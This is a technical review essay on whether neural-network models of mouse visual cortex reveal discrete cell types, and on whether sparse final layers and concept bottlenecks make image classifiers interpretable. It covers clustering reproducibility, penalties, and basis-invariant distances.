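### Mixing across orientations

Sharing kernels across orientations restricts how the features can mix. Suppose one feature responds to edges and another to corners. In an ordinary core, we could mix the two at 0 degrees and leave them separate at 45 degrees. The 2018 core doesn't allow this, because a feature's eight orientations all come from the same kernel, so changing one changes the others in the same way.

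The earlier mixing, which treats all orientations alike, can still replace the edge feature with edge plus corner. We can also add a corner turned 45 degrees from the edge, as long as that angle is the same in all eight versions.

An unrestricted mixing of 128 feature maps has 128², or 16,384, free numbers. With sharing, there is one free number for each pair of old and new features at each of eight relative angles, which gives 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048. (The 256 free numbers mentioned earlier are the ones that mix features at the same orientation.) Sharing therefore removes seven-eighths of the free numbers, but we can still mix edges with corners, which would change a neuron's label.

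### Sixteen groups of neurons

Ecker and colleagues assigned each neuron to one of 16 groups according to its strongest feature. They called this "to some extent arbitrary" and said they were not claiming that there are exactly 16 types, or even that these neurons fall into distinct types. They considered the groups a useful compact description because one feature accounted for more than half the energy in most neurons. They also wrote that it was unclear whether sparse feature weights were desirable, since a neuron's function might not align with any of the few features in the model.

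To see what the neurons in each group had in common, they used the model to generate a strongly activating image for each of 16 neurons per group. They started each image from noise and repeatedly adjusted it to increase the neuron's predicted response. Images within a group showed similar patterns at different orientations. Some groups preferred the striped patches that textbooks associate with V1, but many preferred a central spot with a contrasting surround, often shaped like a crescent.

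These images help explain what the features respond to, but they are weak evidence for types. Ecker and colleagues showed only the neurons with the sparsest weights in each group, chosen from those the model predicted reasonably well. These 256 neurons are about 4% of the population, and the selection leaves out the neurons most likely to fall between groups.

Later work by some of the same researchers moved away from treating each feature as a type. In *Rotation-Invariant Clustering of Neuronal Responses in Primary Visual Cortex* (2020), Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues wrote that feature maps in these models generally don't correspond directly to groups of neurons. They instead clustered neurons by their full lists of weights, after removing differences in preferred orientation. This approach can find a type whose neurons all use the same mixture of features, which sorting by the largest weight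 can miss. But *Digital twin reveals combinatorial code of non-linear computations* (2022) applied clustering to such lists and found a continuum of functions in mouse V1.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, using recorded responses rather than a model's readout weights. They mapped neurons so that those with similar responses to gratings and moving patterns lay close together. Mouse retinal neurons formed clear clusters that matched known cell types, while V1 neurons formed a continuous sheet across which responses changed gradually.

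They then mapped the units inside the mouse model by Wang and colleagues in the same way. Near the end of the network, the units formed separate clusters, almost one for each feature map. The predicted neurons, which are weighted sums of those features, again formed a continuum. A core always has a finite number of features, but neurons that combine them in gradually varying proportions needn't fall into types.

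## Do the same features and groups return when the model is retrained?

Training a network starts from random numbers. If the recordings and the penalty together determine the features, a second run from different random numbers should produce the same features, apart from their order, sign and scale. If the second run predicts just as well but sorts the neurons into different groups, the groups depend partly on the starting point.

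Two runs may disagree even when the best solution is unique, because one of them may have got stuck at a worse solution. Runs can also agree on the wrong features. In the earlier example with 24 neurons, the L1 penalty is lowest for kernels along the diagonals, so runs that all found the minimum would agree on the wrong kernels.

### Scoring the agreement

We can't compare two runs weight by weight, because feature 3 in one run may be feature 11 in the next. Turishcheva and colleagues instead ask whether the same neurons end up together. They cluster the feature weights from each run and compare the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of neurons:

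$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{AB}{T}$$

$A$ is the number of pairs that share a group in the first run, $B$ is the number that do in the second, and $S$ is the number that do in both. $T$ is the total number of pairs. $E$ is the value of $S$ we would expect if the groups kept their sizes but had random members.

Suppose one run sorts six neurons into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another sorts them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Then $A$ is 6, $B$ is 7, $S$ is 4 and $T$ is 15, so $E$ is 2.8 and the ARI is 1.2/3.7, or 0.32. The runs agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, but the ARI is much lower than 10/15 because it corrects for chance, and random groups of these sizes would agree on about half of the pairs. Identical groupings score 1 even if their groups are labelled differently, and groupings that agree less than expected by chance score below 0. Turishcheva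 and colleagues report that their results don't depend on using this score.

### Seven mice and two readouts

Turishcheva and colleagues used recordings of 54,569 V1 neurons from seven mice. The model's core followed the design of Ecker and colleagues, with 16 features at each of eight orientations, so each neuron had 128 feature weights. They trained every version of the model from three random seeds. Before clustering, they removed differences in preferred orientation by shifting each neuron's weights through the eight orientations so that the weights of different neurons matched as closely as possible. They then used k-means to sort the neurons into between 5 and 100 groups.

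They compared the factorised readout with the newer *Gaussian readout*, which Konstantin-Klemens Lurz and colleagues introduced in 2020. It replaces the spatial mask with a single position, so a neuron needs two coordinates instead of a weight for every place in the image. Its prediction, before any final nonlinear function, is

$$\hat r_n = \sum_k w_{kn}\, c_k(p_n)$$

where $c_k(p_n)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at the neuron's position $p_n$. If $p_n$ falls between grid points, the model interpolates from the four nearest values.

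Those four values contain little information about whether another part of the image would work better. During training, the model therefore draws the position at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution whose centre and width it learns. Wang and colleagues, who use the same kind of readout, saw the width shrink by itself during training. After training, the model reads each feature at the centre.

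The Gaussian readout doesn't need an L1 penalty to locate a neuron, and without one it predicted better than the factorised readout. But its groups were less reproducible, with a lower ARI than the factorised readout's at every number of groups tested. The factorised readout's feature weights were also much sparser, so Turishcheva and colleagues suspected that the penalty explained the difference.

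### Clusters that don't come back

To test this, they added a strong L1 penalty, equal for all neurons, to the Gaussian readout. The distribution of weights became similar to that of the factorised readout, and the weights formed more distinct clumps when plotted with t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. Yet the ARI didn't improve, because the penalty had forced many weights to zero, but not in the same way in every run.

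When the neurons are spread evenly around a circle, every run makes some of them one-hot, but not necessarily the same ones.

*The landscape of functional neuron embeddings depends on regularization* (Turishcheva, Dobrev and colleagues, 2024) found that the clumps in plots of penalised readout weights depended mainly on the strength of the readout penalty, not on the type of readout. Stronger penalties gave clearer clumps but worse predictions, in models of both still images and video. Changing the penalties on the core's kernels made no difference. Such clumps are therefore poor evidence for cell types unless the same neurons clump together after retraining.

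### How a mask weakens the penalty

Something other than sparsity must have made the factorised readout more consistent. Turishcheva and colleagues pointed to its penalty, which covers the mask and the feature weights together. Training can therefore lower the penalty on the feature weights by shrinking them and enlarging the mask to compensate. For example, if the absolute values of a neuron's mask weights add up to 1 and those of its feature weights add up to 3, doubling the mask weights and halving the feature weights reduces the total penalty from 4 to 3.5.

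For a given product $s$ of the two sums, a neuron's total penalty is lowest when the sums are equal, and it is then $2\sqrt{s}$. A small change in $s$ changes this minimum by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, so the same change has a third of the effect for a neuron with $s = 9$ as for one with $s = 1$. Although the formula looks uniform across neurons, the penalty on increasing $s$ is therefore weaker for neurons with large masks and large weights.

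Turishcheva and colleagues built this flexibility into the Gaussian readout with an *adaptive* penalty:

$$\gamma \sum_n \beta_n \sum_k |w_{kn}|$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $\beta_n$ is a multiplier that the model learns for neuron $n$. A further term in the loss keeps the multipliers near 1. When that term was weak, training lowered almost all the multipliers, which largely removed the penalty. When it was stronger, training shifted the penalty from some neurons to others, and the average multiplier stayed close to 1.

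This version produced more consistent groups than either the factorised readout or the uniform penalty, and it predicted as well as the model without a penalty. Still, Turishcheva and colleagues considered the consistency "not very high" in absolute terms.

### Removing surplus features

Duplicate features could explain some of the remaining disagreement, since two neurons with the same function can use different copies. To remove duplicates, Turishcheva and colleagues switched off each of the core's output channels in turn and measured the loss in accuracy. They deleted the channel that mattered least, trained the smaller model a little further, and repeated this until one channel was left.

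Removing a third to a half of the channels did not reduce accuracy, and removing the first few improved it slightly. A smaller share could be removed from models with a stronger L1 penalty, presumably because the penalty had already discouraged redundant channels.

Pruning made the groups noticeably more consistent, but only in models with a penalty on the feature weights. This fits the earlier algebra, because deleting duplicates doesn't stop the remaining features from mixing. The unpruned model with the adaptive penalty still had the best balance of consistency and accuracy.

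### Consistent groups, distorted tuning

Neuroscientists also describe neurons by their *tuning*, which is how the response changes as one property of the image varies. To measure orientation tuning, Turishcheva and colleagues found the striped patch that best activated a model neuron, rotated it, and fitted a sine wave to the predicted responses. Their orientation tuning index is the height of the wave divided by the average response. They also measured surround suppression, a drop in response when a pattern spreads beyond the neuron's preferred region.

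The table shows how well these measurements agreed between runs. The error is the difference between two runs relative to the difference between a neuron and the average neuron, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means the two differences are about equal.

| Readout | Correlation of predictions between runs | Error in orientation tuning | Error in surround suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
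| Gaussian, no penalty | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian, strong uniform penalty | 0.86 | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| Gaussian, adaptive penalty | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The strong uniform penalty flattened the tuning curves by pulling responses towards their average, so neurons appeared less selective for orientation and less affected by their surround. The adaptive penalty had the same effect, but weaker. The model with the most consistent groups therefore gave less reproducible tuning than the older factorised model, and its tuning curves were biased. Some of the larger errors may come from the score itself, which divides by the difference between neurons, because flatter curves make that difference smaller.

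Mixing leaves predictions exactly the same, but the predictions of these runs agreed only at 0.76 to 0.86 (first column). Some of the disagreement about groups must therefore be disagreement about what the neurons compute, which no choice of basis could remove.

### Training the weights to cluster

Nellen and colleagues tested whether neurons come in distinct types by adding a term to the loss that pulls the feature weights into clusters. If the types exist, the term should make the groups more reproducible without harming predictions. Otherwise, a strong pull should erase real differences between neurons and make predictions worse.

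The DECEMber method first trains an ordinary model for a few rounds with the adaptive penalty in place. It then uses k-means to find starting centres for a chosen number of clusters. Each later training step calculates the probability that each neuron belongs to each cluster, updates the centres and widths of the clusters, and adjusts the network to move the probabilities towards more decisive targets. For two clusters of equal size, a neuron with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets targets of 0.94 and 0.06, which come from squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1.

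Learning the widths was necessary. Nellen and colleagues simulated 2,500 linear neurons of two types, each with 30 weights, all close to 1 in one type and close to 1.5 in the other. An earlier method with a fixed width moved both cluster centres to the same point. Each neuron was then equally likely to belong to either cluster. Squaring and rescaling equal probabilities leaves them unchanged, so the clustering term fell to zero even though the method had found no clusters. DECEMber, which learns the widths, found both types.

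| Recordings | Agreement between runs | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Marmoset retina | ARI of 0.96 | Correlation of 0.81 |
| Mouse retina | Better than without the clustering term | Preserved |
| Mouse V1 | About twice the ARI without the clustering term | Preserved unless the term was strong |
| Macaque V4 | About twice the ARI without the clustering term | Preserved |

V4 is a later visual area, and its model used a third kind of readout, in which the location read from depends on the image. The marmoset result shows that the method can give nearly identical groups when cell types exist. The marmoset retina is an easier problem than mouse cortex, though, because the training data included only 235 cells from two retinas, with four labelled types in the first.

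In mouse V1, Nellen and colleagues' model was as consistent as the earlier model with the rotating core and predicted responses better. When they strengthened the clustering term, the plots showed increasingly separate clusters, but beyond a certain strength the predictions got worse and the ARI stopped improving. They argue that training was then creating clusters by removing real differences between neurons.

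### Why a peak would matter

Nellen and colleagues tried between 5 and 60 clusters in V1. They expected the ARI to peak at the true number of types if there was one, found no clear peak, and concluded that V1 probably has no discrete functional types.

A simple calculation shows why they looked for a peak instead of just a high score. Suppose neurons lie evenly around a circle, with no types, and each run cuts the circle into $k$ equal arcs from a random starting point. The average ARI between two runs is

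$$\frac{2/3 - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

The ARI between runs is 0.33 for two groups, 0.58 for five, 0.63 for ten and 0.65 for twenty. The runs agree far better than chance because neighbouring neurons usually fall in the same arc. The ARI rises steadily with the number of groups, without a peak. If the circle instead held five tight clumps of neurons, asking for five groups would give an ARI of 1, while any other number would force the method to merge or split clumps in ways that could vary between runs. A doubled ARI is therefore compatible with a continuum, and Nellen and colleagues recognise this by describing it as evidence of local structure.

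The missing peak is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the V1 model used an ordinary convolutional core. With such a core, neurons of the same type that prefer different orientations would have different readout weights, so the best number of clusters needn't equal the number of types. Very unequal type sizes or noisy weight estimates could also flatten the peak.

### Distances that depend on the basis

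Both studies cluster neurons by their weights, and mixing the features changes the distances between those weights. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features each have a variance of 1, and three neurons have weights A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (2, 0). Neuron C computes the same function as A but responds twice as strongly.

We can keep the first feature and replace the second with 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. The new feature also has a variance of 1, so it meets the normalisation constraint. To keep the predictions the same, the neurons' weights must be A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (2, 0).

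| Pair | Squared distance before mixing | Squared distance after mixing | Mean squared difference in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B and C | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

If we use k-means to form two groups, the best grouping puts A with B before mixing and A with C afterwards, even though the neurons have not changed. Two runs with identical predictions could therefore have a low ARI.

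The last column suggests a better distance. Let $f$ be the list of feature values at one position, centred so that each feature averages zero over the images, and let $C$ now be the features' covariance matrix. It has their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Define

$$d_{ij}^2 = (w_i - w_j)^\top C\,(w_i - w_j)$$

Because $C$ is the average of $ff^\top$, this equals the average of $\big(w_i^\top f - w_j^\top f\big)^2$. It is the mean squared difference between the two neurons' linear predictions if both looked at the same position. Mixing with a matrix $M$ turns the features into $M^\top f$, the weights into $M^{-1}w$ and the covariance into $M^\top C M$. Then

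$$(w_i - w_j)^\top (M^{-1})^\top\, M^\top C M\, M^{-1}(w_i - w_j) = d_{ij}^2$$

so the distance stays the same. In the example, the covariance after mixing is 0.8, and the difference between A and B is (1, −1), which gives 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, as before.

This distance also handles duplicate features correctly: if two features are identical, neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at distance 0. We can easily use this distance with standard k-means software by factoring $C$ as $LL^\top$ and clustering $L^\top w$ instead of $w$. If the core rotates its features, we would still need to align the neurons' orientations before clustering.

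DECEMber in its present form wouldn't avoid the problem. It gives each cluster a separate width along each feature, which Nellen and colleagues chose to limit overfitting, so the clusters can stretch only along the axes of the current basis. Clusters that can stretch in any direction would change along with the features, but they would require estimating many more parameters.

Retraining with this distance would help show why the runs are inconsistent. If the ARI rose sharply, much of the earlier disagreement came from mixing or duplicates. If it stayed low, either the runs learned different functions or the neurons had no stable groups. However, the distance depends on which images we use to calculate $C$, and it ignores any nonlinear function after the weighted sum. Without the barcode, it can also show only that two neurons are similar, not which features they share.

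### Predicting anatomy and wiring

Some researchers avoid having to match features between runs by training one core, freezing it, and fitting every neuron to its features. Wang and colleagues did this for a mouse in the MICrONS project, which recorded neurons' activity and then mapped their shapes and connections with an electron microscope. They used each neuron's 512 feature weights as a "functional barcode".

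A linear classifier using these weights correctly identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to 68% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For 11 anatomical types of excitatory neuron (neurons that stimulate the cells they connect to), it was right 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. The types lie at different depths, and recording quality also varies with depth, so the classifier might have been detecting depth alone. Wang and colleagues found, however, that the weights improved on predictions from depth.

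They also compared weights for neurons recorded in more than one session. A neuron's weights from different sessions were more alike than the weights of different neurons nearby. This shows that new recordings can reproduce a neuron's weights when the features are fixed, but the comparison doesn't test whether training a new core would reproduce the features. The classification results don't depend on the same features returning, because a linear classifier can compensate for any invertible mixing of them, apart from the effect of any penalty on its own weights.

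Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the same frozen core to ask whether similar neurons connect to each other. They traced connections from 148 neurons to 4,811 others. They compared the connected pairs with pairs whose branches came within five micrometres without forming a synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals another.

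The measure of similarity between two neurons' feature weights was the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for weights in the same proportions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Among pairs with the opportunity to connect, neurons with more similar weights formed more synapses. Neurons with nearby positions in the visual field had branches that ran alongside each other for longer, but their nearness generally didn't add to the chance of a synapse. A single measure of similarity that combined feature weights ("what") with position ("where") would have hidden this difference.

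Cosines also depend on the basis. In our example, the cosine between A and B is 0.8 before mixing and 0 afterwards, so a different core with the same predictions could have given different similarities. But Ding and colleagues found the same preference for similar partners when they compared the neurons' predicted responses to videos, and again with the recorded responses. Mixing can't affect either comparison, so this objection doesn't undermine the general finding that similar neurons tend to connect.

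The separate result about features relies more heavily on the weights. We could check it with a cosine that uses the covariance matrix:

$$\frac{w_i^\top C w_j}{\sqrt{(w_i^\top C w_i)(w_j^\top C w_j)}}$$

This is the correlation between the two linear predictions at a common position, so position doesn't affect the comparison. It is 0.8 for A and B in either basis. Ding and colleagues treat their model as a black box and advise care in interpreting its internal representations.

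The positions are easier to verify because mixing doesn't affect them. Wang and colleagues' learned positions reproduced the known map of the visual field across the cortex. In *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (2026), positions from a Gaussian readout likewise followed the anatomical layout of the recorded nerve endings.

### Types or a continuum?

Earlier studies of visual cortex saw dense regions in the space of feature weights, which some researchers interpreted as possible distinct types of neurons. Published estimates for excitatory neurons in mouse visual cortex range from 20 to 50 types. Anatomy adds some support, since the feature weights carry information about types that other researchers defined from the neurons' shapes. But the classifier was only 32% accurate, and anatomical types could differ in their average function and still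 overlap heavily.

The evidence from retraining favours a continuum rather than distinct groups. A penalty can produce the dense regions, and they don't reliably contain the same neurons when the model is retrained. Training the weights to cluster didn't reveal a preferred number of groups. Nellen and colleagues also cite studies that found no clear boundaries in neurons' shapes or electrical properties.

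The earlier maps, which show clusters in the retina and a continuum in V1, are useful here because they came from recorded responses and so don't depend on a basis. Dyballa and colleagues published the data in 2024, and Bertram and colleagues replotted them. Dyballa and colleagues also found that even the weakly selective responses in cortex, which occur only in inhibitory neurons, blend into more selective ones instead of forming a separate group.

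For now, the visual function of excitatory neurons seems better described as a continuum, though that wouldn't rule out distinct cell types. Nellen and colleagues point out that even in the retina, function alone gives coarser types than function combined with anatomy and genetics. They recommend combining the same kinds of evidence in cortex, where two neurons might respond alike to every image in an experiment but differ in the genes they express or the cells they connect to.

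## Does a sparse final layer make an image classifier readable?

In an image classifier, the hidden layers are the core, the last layer is the readout, and each unit is a class. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, averages each of its 2,048 final feature maps over all positions. This gives one number $f_k$ per feature, and the score of class $c$ is

$$y_c = \sum_k w_{kc}\, f_k + b_c$$

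where $b_c$ is a constant for the class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Averaging replaces the spatial mask, so the readout consists of feature weights alone. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, that makes about two million weights, or 2,048 per class, which is far too many to read.

In an image classifier, the final layer's weights help explain why the network called a photograph a dog. Unlike in the search for cell types, we don't need the weights to discover groups, because we already know the classes.

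A sparsity penalty can change the features only if we train them along with the readout. If the features are frozen, the penalty can only select among the axes the network already has. With the single-pixel features from our earlier example, a class that depends on edges needs both features, however strong the penalty is. If we train the features too, the network can replace them with better ones.

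### Selecting from frozen features

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, studied the frozen case. They took trained networks, standardised the features, and refitted only the last layer with an *elastic net*, which adds this penalty on the weights $\beta$:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_k \beta_k^2 + \alpha \sum_k |\beta_k|\right)$$

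The method combines an L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which makes the fit more stable when features are correlated. Existing software couldn't handle a problem the size of ImageNet, but a solver written for this method fits a whole series of models, from all weights zero to fully dense, in hours on one graphics processor.

Wong and colleagues found that about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier. For their other tests, they chose the sparsest model within 5% of the best validation accuracy. It classified 72.2% of images correctly, compared with 74.0% for the dense layer.

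They also tested whether reading only the largest weights of the dense layer would give the same benefit. Keeping only each class's ten largest weights reduced the dense model's accuracy to 58.5%. Deleting those ten instead gave 55.2%, so the dense model also relies heavily on its other weights. The sparse model scored 69.8% with only its ten largest weights per class and 10.8% without them.

### Can people predict the model?

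To test whether the shorter lists help people, Wong and colleagues ran about 1,000 trials with online workers. Each worker saw pictures of five features that the model used for some class, along with their weights, but not the class name. The worker then guessed which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. Workers were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense layer, compared with 33% for random guessing.

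Some of that difference must arise because the five features are a large part of a 20-feature list but a tiny part of a 2,048-feature list. Even if they were perfectly clear, they would predict the dense model poorly. In a more direct test of the features, workers saw images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature and had to say whether the images shared a pattern. They found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for features from the sparse layer, which suggests that the penalty also tends to select clearer features.

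A sparse final layer can't make a given feature any clearer, though. Synthetic pictures of what an ordinary network's features respond to are often hard to interpret, so Wong and colleagues made their main figures with a network trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input.

### Training features to fit a short list

Twenty features are still a lot to keep in mind. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, cut the list to five per class, drawn from 50 features in total, and retrained the network to use them. The retrained network kept 97% to 100% of the dense model's accuracy on four datasets.

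The limit of 50 features in total matters as much as the limit of five per class. With enough features, each class can have its own detector, just as each neuron can have its own kernel, and the explanation for "dog" becomes "the dog feature was active". In one publicly available version of ResNet-50, an average of 1.1 frozen features per class already gives 66% accuracy on ImageNet. With only 50 features and five per class, each feature has to serve an average of 100 of the 1,000 classes.

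In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) replace the weights with a yes-or-no assignment of features to classes, so a class's score is the sum of its assigned features. They first train a dense network, with an extra term in the loss that encourages features to respond to different parts of the image. An optimiser then picks 50 features and assigns exactly five to each class, favouring features that correlate with the class and avoiding near-duplicates. No two classes may have the same five. Finally, they freeze the assignment and retrain the rest of the network, so the features adapt to the classes that share them.

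*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) added a requirement that many similar classes share four of their five features, and a loss term that encourages all of a class's features to respond when the class is present. The table compares these models with a dense ResNet-50 and with the solver of Wong and colleagues, restricted to five frozen features per class. CUB is a dataset of 200 bird species.

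| Model | Features used on ImageNet | Features per class | ImageNet accuracy | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | 2,048 | 76.1% | 86.6% |
| Sparse, frozen features | 1,627 | 5 | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 74.2% | 85.1% |
| CHiQPM | 50 | 5 | 75.3% | 85.3% |

The frozen model had more features to choose from and could give them any weights, yet it lost 18 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, while QPM lost two. The obvious explanation is that the frozen features weren't suited to a classifier that uses only a few per class, and that retraining changed them.

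Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, provide a cleaner test. They froze a large pretrained network, DINOv2, and trained a small adapter network between it and the readout. Adding layers to the adapter greatly improved accuracy with a sparse readout but made no measurable difference with a dense one. A single linear layer could already undo any linear mixing of the frozen features, so the gain from more layers suggests that the sparse readout needed new nonlinear features as well as a better basis. With five features per class, the model reached 88.3% accuracy on CUB, slightly above the 87.9% of an ordinary linear readout from 768 frozen features.

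### Is the assignment unique?

Once QPM's assignment is frozen, the features can no longer mix freely, because the readout can't change to compensate. If no column of the assignment is a combination of the others, the class scores determine all 50 features. In that case, the only change to the features that leaves the predicted probabilities the same is adding an equal amount to all of them, which raises every class's score by five times that amount.

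The assignment is much less certain. Norrenbrock and colleagues gave the optimiser three days to find better assignments for CUB. It improved the objective by 0.5%, so the assignments must have changed, but accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Different assignments can therefore work about equally well, and retraining would shape different features to fit them.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the lists resemble the way people compare classes. To measure this resemblance, Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 25 pairs of bird species that human annotators had described most similarly. They divided the similarity of each model's feature lists for these pairs by the similarity of the human descriptions. The score was 29% for the model from *Take 5*, 48% for QPM and 75% for CHiQPM, although all three models had accuracies between 84.5% and 85.3% on CUB. Part of CHiQPM's lead comes from its design,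 which forces classes that are similar in the dense network to share features.

### What the readability scores measure

These studies rely mainly on formulas, whereas Wong and colleagues tested people. One formula, *contrastiveness*, measures how cleanly a feature switches between off and on. It fits two bell curves to the feature's values and subtracts their overlap from one. On ImageNet the average was 72% for the dense model, 89% for QPM and 99.9% for CHiQPM. A clear switch helps a reader, but a feature that came on only for albatrosses and pickup trucks could also score 100%.

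*Class-independence* is the share of a feature's activity that falls outside its most strongly associated class. A low score means that a feature merely detects one class, but a high score doesn't show that it is readable, since the dense model scores 98.0% on CUB, higher than QPM's 97.0%.

Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much of the activity behind a prediction fell on the bird rather than the background. Their model scored 95%, compared with 43% for the ordinary linear readout. However, a variant whose features had no direct connection to places in the image scored up to 99%, so they consider the measure less meaningful for that variant. Being active on the bird is also a weak requirement, since a feature can meet it and still respond to several unrelated properties of the bird.

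### When random names work as well as real ones

Concept-bottleneck models seem to avoid the problem of unclear features by naming the features in advance. The network first scores concepts such as "curved beak" or "red wing", then computes the class from those scores. Oikarinen, Das and colleagues build the concept layer without human labels in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). They fit the last layer with Wong and colleagues' solver, leaving 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

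Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested how much the names contribute by comparing visual descriptions written by the language model GPT-3 with random words. Classifiers using 512 descriptions were as accurate as those using 512 random words.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a theorem that explains why. Suppose the frozen network, or *backbone*, describes each image with $d$ numbers $z$, and each of $k$ concept scores is a weighted sum of them. Now choose all those weights at random. Any class score of the form $w^\top z + b$ can be approximated by a dense linear layer on the random concepts, with an average squared error of at most

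$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{for } k<d, \qquad 0 \quad\text{for } k\ge d$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of $z$ in any direction. With half as many concepts as dimensions, the bound is half what it would be with none. With $d$ concepts the error vanishes, because $d$ random directions almost certainly span the whole space.

A backbone with two numbers is enough to see this. Suppose the score for "gull" is $2z_1 - z_2$, and an image has $z = (3, 1)$, which gives 5. We define two arbitrary concepts, $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$, and name them "long beak" and "loud music". Their values are 4 and 2. Half the first plus one and a half times the second is again 5, and the same weights reproduce the gull score for every image. Swapping the names changes the explanation and nothing else. It is the same freedom as replacing kernels with others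 that span the same subspace, except that the features now carry English labels that make them look meaningful. ("Loud music" is a real example, which Srivastava and colleagues found among the concepts of a label-free model.)

### Five concepts per class

If a class may use only five concepts, its weight vector must lie in the span of those five, which is a small part of a space with hundreds of dimensions. Random concepts should then do badly. Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at a fixed average number of concepts per class. Their model uses an object detector to find which proposed concepts are visible in each training image, and learns to score concepts from those labels. The table gives accuracy at five concepts per class. CLIP is a network trained to match images with text.

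| Backbone and dataset | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, CUB | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-18, CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit separates random concepts from VLG-CBM's in every row, but in the last row random concepts beat the label-free model's named concepts by 15 points. One likely reason is that this backbone already separates the species well, so even arbitrary directions distinguish them. The solver also had 512 random concepts to choose from, which allows about 290 billion sets of five. A limit on concepts per class is much weaker than a limit on total concepts, and good accuracy under a per-class limit doesn't show that the names are right.

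If a model was trained without a five-weight limit, showing only the five largest weights for each class can leave out weights that affect its predictions. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but those five, the label-free model changed 49% of its predictions on CUB, and two other concept models changed 81% and 98%.

### What named concepts respond to

Later work has looked for the same problem in concepts learned from labels. A concept score can match its label well and still *leak*, meaning it carries information about the class that the concept doesn't contain. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage by training one linear classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's scores. If the scores predict the class better than the true labels do, they must contain extra information.

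Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for birds in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. Given human labels for 112 concepts in each image, the best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while popular concept models exceed 70%. The human labels are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, but the large gap raises the question of where the extra accuracy comes from.

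Much of the species information in the concept scores came from outside the part of the bird that each concept describes. When Saralajew and colleagues limited each score to a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, the species accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores often relied on the wrong patch. The usual training labels are identical for all images of a species, so anything that identifies the species also predicts the labels for its wing and tail. The strongest response was near the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the network often used the head to predict both. With separate labels for each image, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

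Saralajew and colleagues also trained the local concept scores to predict the species at the same time. The accuracy of predicting species from the scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. Training features together with a readout can therefore move the features away from human concepts, although this experiment used no sparsity penalty on the readout.

Leakage isn't inevitable. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a control that gives each training image the concept labels of another image, chosen at random. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or its class, so if a retrained model still classifies well, information must be reaching it some other way. The paper's proposed model showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one.

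### Using a short list of unclear features

A short list of features can be useful before anyone knows what they mean. Wong and colleagues found that over 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet could be corrected by setting a single feature to zero. An engineer can find that feature by trying each one on the list. Workers were also shown pictures of these features without being told the correct class or the predicted one. They judged that the feature behind the wrong answer matched the image 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature, so in many cases people could also see what had caused the error.

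Short lists also make classes easy to compare. QPM gives Rottweilers and Dobermans the same features except for one, which responds to the head. We can predict from the lists alone that the model may confuse the two breeds when this feature fails to respond properly. Norrenbrock and colleagues show several such mistakes in photographs where the dog's head is hidden or at an odd angle.

Naming the feature is riskier. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that when QPM was trained on a mixture of bird species and car models, many features served both. A feature shared by gulls and convertibles raises the scores of convertibles whenever a gull appears. This rarely causes a wrong answer, because the other four features of a convertible stay low, so there is little training pressure to separate the two. As in our example with three cell types and two kernels, the model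 has too few features to give each pattern its own.

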